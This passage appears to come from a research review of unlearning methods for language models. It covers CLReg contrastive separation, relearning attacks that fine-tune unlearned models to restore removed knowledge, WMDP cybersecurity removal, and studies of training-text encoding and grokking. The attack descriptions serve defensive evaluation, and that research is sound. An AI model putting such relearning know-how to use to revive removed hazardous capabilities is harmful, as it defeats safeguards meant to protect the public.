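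An attacker who has biology papers, however, can use them to activate the right inputs directly. Separation may even help this attacker. If a developer can remove biology without disturbing the model's other abilities, the attacker can presumably rebuild it without disturbing those abilities or having to repair them.

The missing test would take little compute, because the six models already exist and Shilov and colleagues needed only 350 fine-tuning steps to restore deleted biology knowledge to a model of this size. One attack should use biology text and another only general text.

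### Pushing representations apart after training

Tang and Khanna changed the representations of finished models instead. Most of their experiments use Llama models fine-tuned on TOFU, a benchmark that describes 200 invented authors. The shaping therefore happens after pretraining but before unlearning.

Their method, CLReg, adds a contrastive loss, which trains a model to place some pairs of inputs close together and others far apart. For each forget question, another language model writes paraphrases in advance. CLReg averages the last layer's activations for the question to get a vector $f$, does the same for a paraphrase to get $f^{+}$, and collects 32 vectors $r_j$ from retain examples. One version of the loss is

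$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CL}} = -\frac{2\tau}{B_f B_r}\sum_{i}\sum_{j} \ln \sigma\!\left(\frac{s(f_i, f_i^{+}) - s(f_i, r_j)}{\tau}\right)$$

where $s$ is the cosine similarity, $\sigma$ is a function that rises from 0 to 1, $\tau$ controls how sharply the loss responds to differences, and $B_f$ and $B_r$ are the numbers of forget and retain examples. The loss is low when every forget question is much closer to its own paraphrase than to any retain example.

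With a single retain example, a training step moves $f$ in the direction $f^{+} - r$. This changes the similarity between $f$ and $r$ by an amount proportional to $s(f^{+}, r) - 1$, which is negative unless the paraphrase and the retain example coincide. With 32 retain examples, a decrease is not guaranteed, but the condition for moving away from their weighted average held in 94% of the updates that Tang and Khanna logged. The derivation also assumes that each vector can move independently. In a real network, changing the weights to move one vector also moves the others, so the measurements are stronger evidence than the derivation.

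Those measurements show separation. On Llama-3.2-3B, adding CLReg to SimNPO, a simplified form of NPO, lowered the entanglement score from 17.2 to 5.6. Adding it to NPO itself lowered the score less, from 25.1 to 18.0.

### Separating first, then unlearning

Tang and Khanna tested whether the separation itself helps or whether CLReg just adds training pressure. They first trained the 3-billion-parameter model for five passes with only the contrastive loss and a loss that preserves retained knowledge. Then they switched CLReg off and ran an unmodified unlearning method for ten passes. As a control, they ran the same unlearning method alone for 15 passes.

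Their unlearning score runs from 0 to 1. It is the harmonic mean of how far the model has moved towards a model retrained without the forget set and how much general usefulness it retains, so a model has to do well on both to score highly.

| Method | 10 passes of unlearning | 15 passes of unlearning | 5 of separation, then 10 of unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimNPO | 0.688 | 0.734 | 0.771 |
| NPO | 0.648 | 0.654 | 0.704 |

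Separating subjects first added 0.037 to SimNPO's score and 0.050 to NPO's, compared with the 15-pass control. These gains are unlikely to be noise, because SimNPO's score in other runs varied by only about 0.002 between random seeds, or 0.005 with CLReg. The control matters for SimNPO because five more passes of plain unlearning account for more than half of the gain that would appear without it.

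However, the first stage itself caused some forgetting. Extraction strength, which is high when a model needs only the start of an answer to complete the rest, fell from 0.890 to 0.434 before any unlearning method had run. General usefulness fell only from 0.666 to 0.637. Tang and Khanna take this as a sign that separation makes forgetting easier, but it also means the later method had less left to remove. A fairer comparison would start both runs from the same extraction strength.

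Leaving CLReg on throughout ten passes of SimNPO gave a score of 0.785, which was better than the staged version's score and took a third less training. A developer who plans to use this method therefore has little reason to separate the subjects first.

CLReg also reduced the damage from repeated removals, which fits the results of Wybitul and colleagues. After four successive requests to remove news articles, SimNPO's score on retained knowledge had fallen by 37% without CLReg and 3% with it. But the version with CLReg forgot less with each request, while plain SimNPO forgot more, and the two finished with similar overall scores. A weaker setting of CLReg did far worse than either, losing 87% of its retained knowledge, so the protection doesn't simply grow with the amount of separation.

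### The attack on jointly trained models

Tang and Khanna ran a relearning attack on models trained with CLReg and an unlearning method at the same time, and compared them with models trained with the unlearning method alone. They did not attack the models in which they had separated the subjects before unlearning. Those models would have better tested whether shaping makes a later unlearning step harder to reverse, and attacking them would have taken only 64 more fine-tuning steps each.

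The attacker had 40 of the 400 forget questions and trained on them for 64 steps, seeing each about six times. Tang and Khanna then tracked the probability of the correct answers over all 400 questions. If $p_0$ is that probability after unlearning and $p_{\text{FT}}$ is the probability before it, the share recovered after $t$ steps is

$$y_t = \frac{p_t - p_0}{p_{\text{FT}} - p_0}$$

They measured this after 0, 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 steps and took the average height of the resulting curve. A lower average means slower relearning.

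| Unlearning method | Alone | With CLReg |
|---|---|---|
| SimNPO (mean of three runs) | 0.329 | 0.228 |
| Gradient difference | 0.383 | 0.130 |
| NPO | 0.068 | 0.077 |

CLReg slowed relearning with two of the three methods. The improvement with SimNPO appeared in all three runs, while the results for the other two methods come from single runs. The model unlearned with NPO relearned very little in this attack even without CLReg, so there was little to improve.

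The averages make the delay look more lasting than it was. Because the measurements are at doubling intervals, the first 16 steps determine five-sevenths of the score but make up only a quarter of the attack. By step 64, the curves with and without CLReg had converged. The experiment is good evidence that CLReg slows early relearning, but the number of steps to full recovery might be almost the same with or without it. Tang and Khanna say the method slows relearning but does not prevent it.

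It is also unclear whether separation caused the delay. If it did, a stronger contrastive loss should give more resistance. With SimNPO and one run per setting, the relearning score fell from 0.310 without CLReg to 0.212 at the weakest setting, then rose to 0.220, 0.241 and 0.251 as the setting got stronger. These later differences are small enough that chance could explain some of them, and Tang and Khanna do not report the entanglement score at each setting. Still, the results don't support the idea that further separation increases resistance.

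The stronger settings also produced gibberish. On questions from the forget set, a classifier that recognises coherent text gave the answers an average score of 0.87 without CLReg, 0.89 at the weakest setting and 0.48 at the strongest. A model earns a better unlearning score by failing to reproduce the forgotten answers, whether it politely declines or repeats the same phrase. The weakest setting kept the answers coherent and still slowed relearning the most.

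The attack also used facts learned through fine-tuning, which can make unlearning look more durable than it is. Tang and Khanna also applied CLReg to the cybersecurity questions in WMDP, using the 7-billion-parameter Zephyr model. Combined with SimNPO, it lowered accuracy from 28.9% to 26.0%, close to chance, with almost no further loss on MMLU. They did not test whether fine-tuning could bring that knowledge back.

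### How the model first learned the facts

Changing the training text may also affect how cleanly a fact can be removed later. Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, fine-tuned three language models on facts about invented people. One version of the text stated each fact in a single sentence, and another gave three paraphrases of it. They then removed some of the facts with gradient ascent, or with a method that trains a copy of the model to memorise the text to be forgotten and subtracts the resulting change in weights.

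They increased the unlearning strength in steps and plotted the share of knowledge left that they wanted to keep against the share left that they wanted to remove. The area under this curve is 0.5 if both disappear at the same rate, and higher if the target knowledge disappears faster. Across this measure and a variant of it, training on paraphrases did at least as well as training on one wording in 44 of 48 comparisons. Many of the differences are small. On the TOFU questions, for example, the variant measure rose from 0.50 to 0.51 in all six comparisons.

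How facts are grouped is more relevant to entanglement. When the text put all the facts about a person in one paragraph and the developer wanted to remove only some of them, most areas were close to 0.5, meaning that unlearning destroyed wanted and unwanted facts at about the same rate. Choosing whole people to forget, so that no paragraph mixed the two kinds of fact, raised the areas by 0.02 to 0.13. Keeping the mixed paragraphs but giving each fact its own sentence raised them by 0.09 to 0.14.

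Wu and colleagues attribute this to entangled representations, but they changed only the text and didn't measure the representations. They also didn't try to make the models relearn the facts. Rewriting the text requires a developer to know roughly what it may have to remove, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the developer could then leave that material out. They answer that people often ask for removal only after a model is in use, and that some people want their details removed while others want theirs kept. The case for separate sentences over filtering is weaker for weapons research, where the developer can decide in advance.

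In *Grokked Models Are Better Unlearners*, Liang and Li (2025) applied the same unlearning methods to checkpoints of image classifiers from before and after grokking. In grokking, a network first fits its training examples, does poorly on new ones for a long time, and then starts to generalise well. Training the classifiers past this point took five to six times as long as ordinary training.

The task was to forget some of the images in two of ten categories. An unlearning method called SCRUB lowered accuracy on the forgotten images from 86.3% to 85.4% in the early checkpoint of the larger network, and from 100% to 79.5% in the later one. After unlearning, the later checkpoint scored 81.9% on new images, so it did about as well on the forgotten images as on ones it had never seen, which is close to the ideal.

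Liang and Li also compared the gradients from forget and retain images. In the early checkpoint their cosine similarity was 0.999, so almost any update that affected one set affected the other. In the later checkpoint it was 0.426. This is more direct evidence of separation than the distance between the two sets' activations, because unlearning uses gradients to update the model. But an attacker who fine-tunes the model also uses gradients, and the image comparisons measure accuracy after unlearning, not how quickly fine-tuning restores it.

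Their language experiment is less informative. The model, Phi-1.5, did not grok the TOFU questions as a whole, so Liang and Li sorted individual questions according to whether their loss had stopped falling by the twentieth of 100 passes. In sets of 50 questions, gradient ascent removed the early-learned ones more thoroughly, leaving an extraction strength of 0.34 compared with 0.52 for the late-learned ones. However, the two sets contain different questions, and those a model learns quickly may simply be easier to remove. Liang and Li also measured forgetting and retention in this comparison without running a relearning attack.
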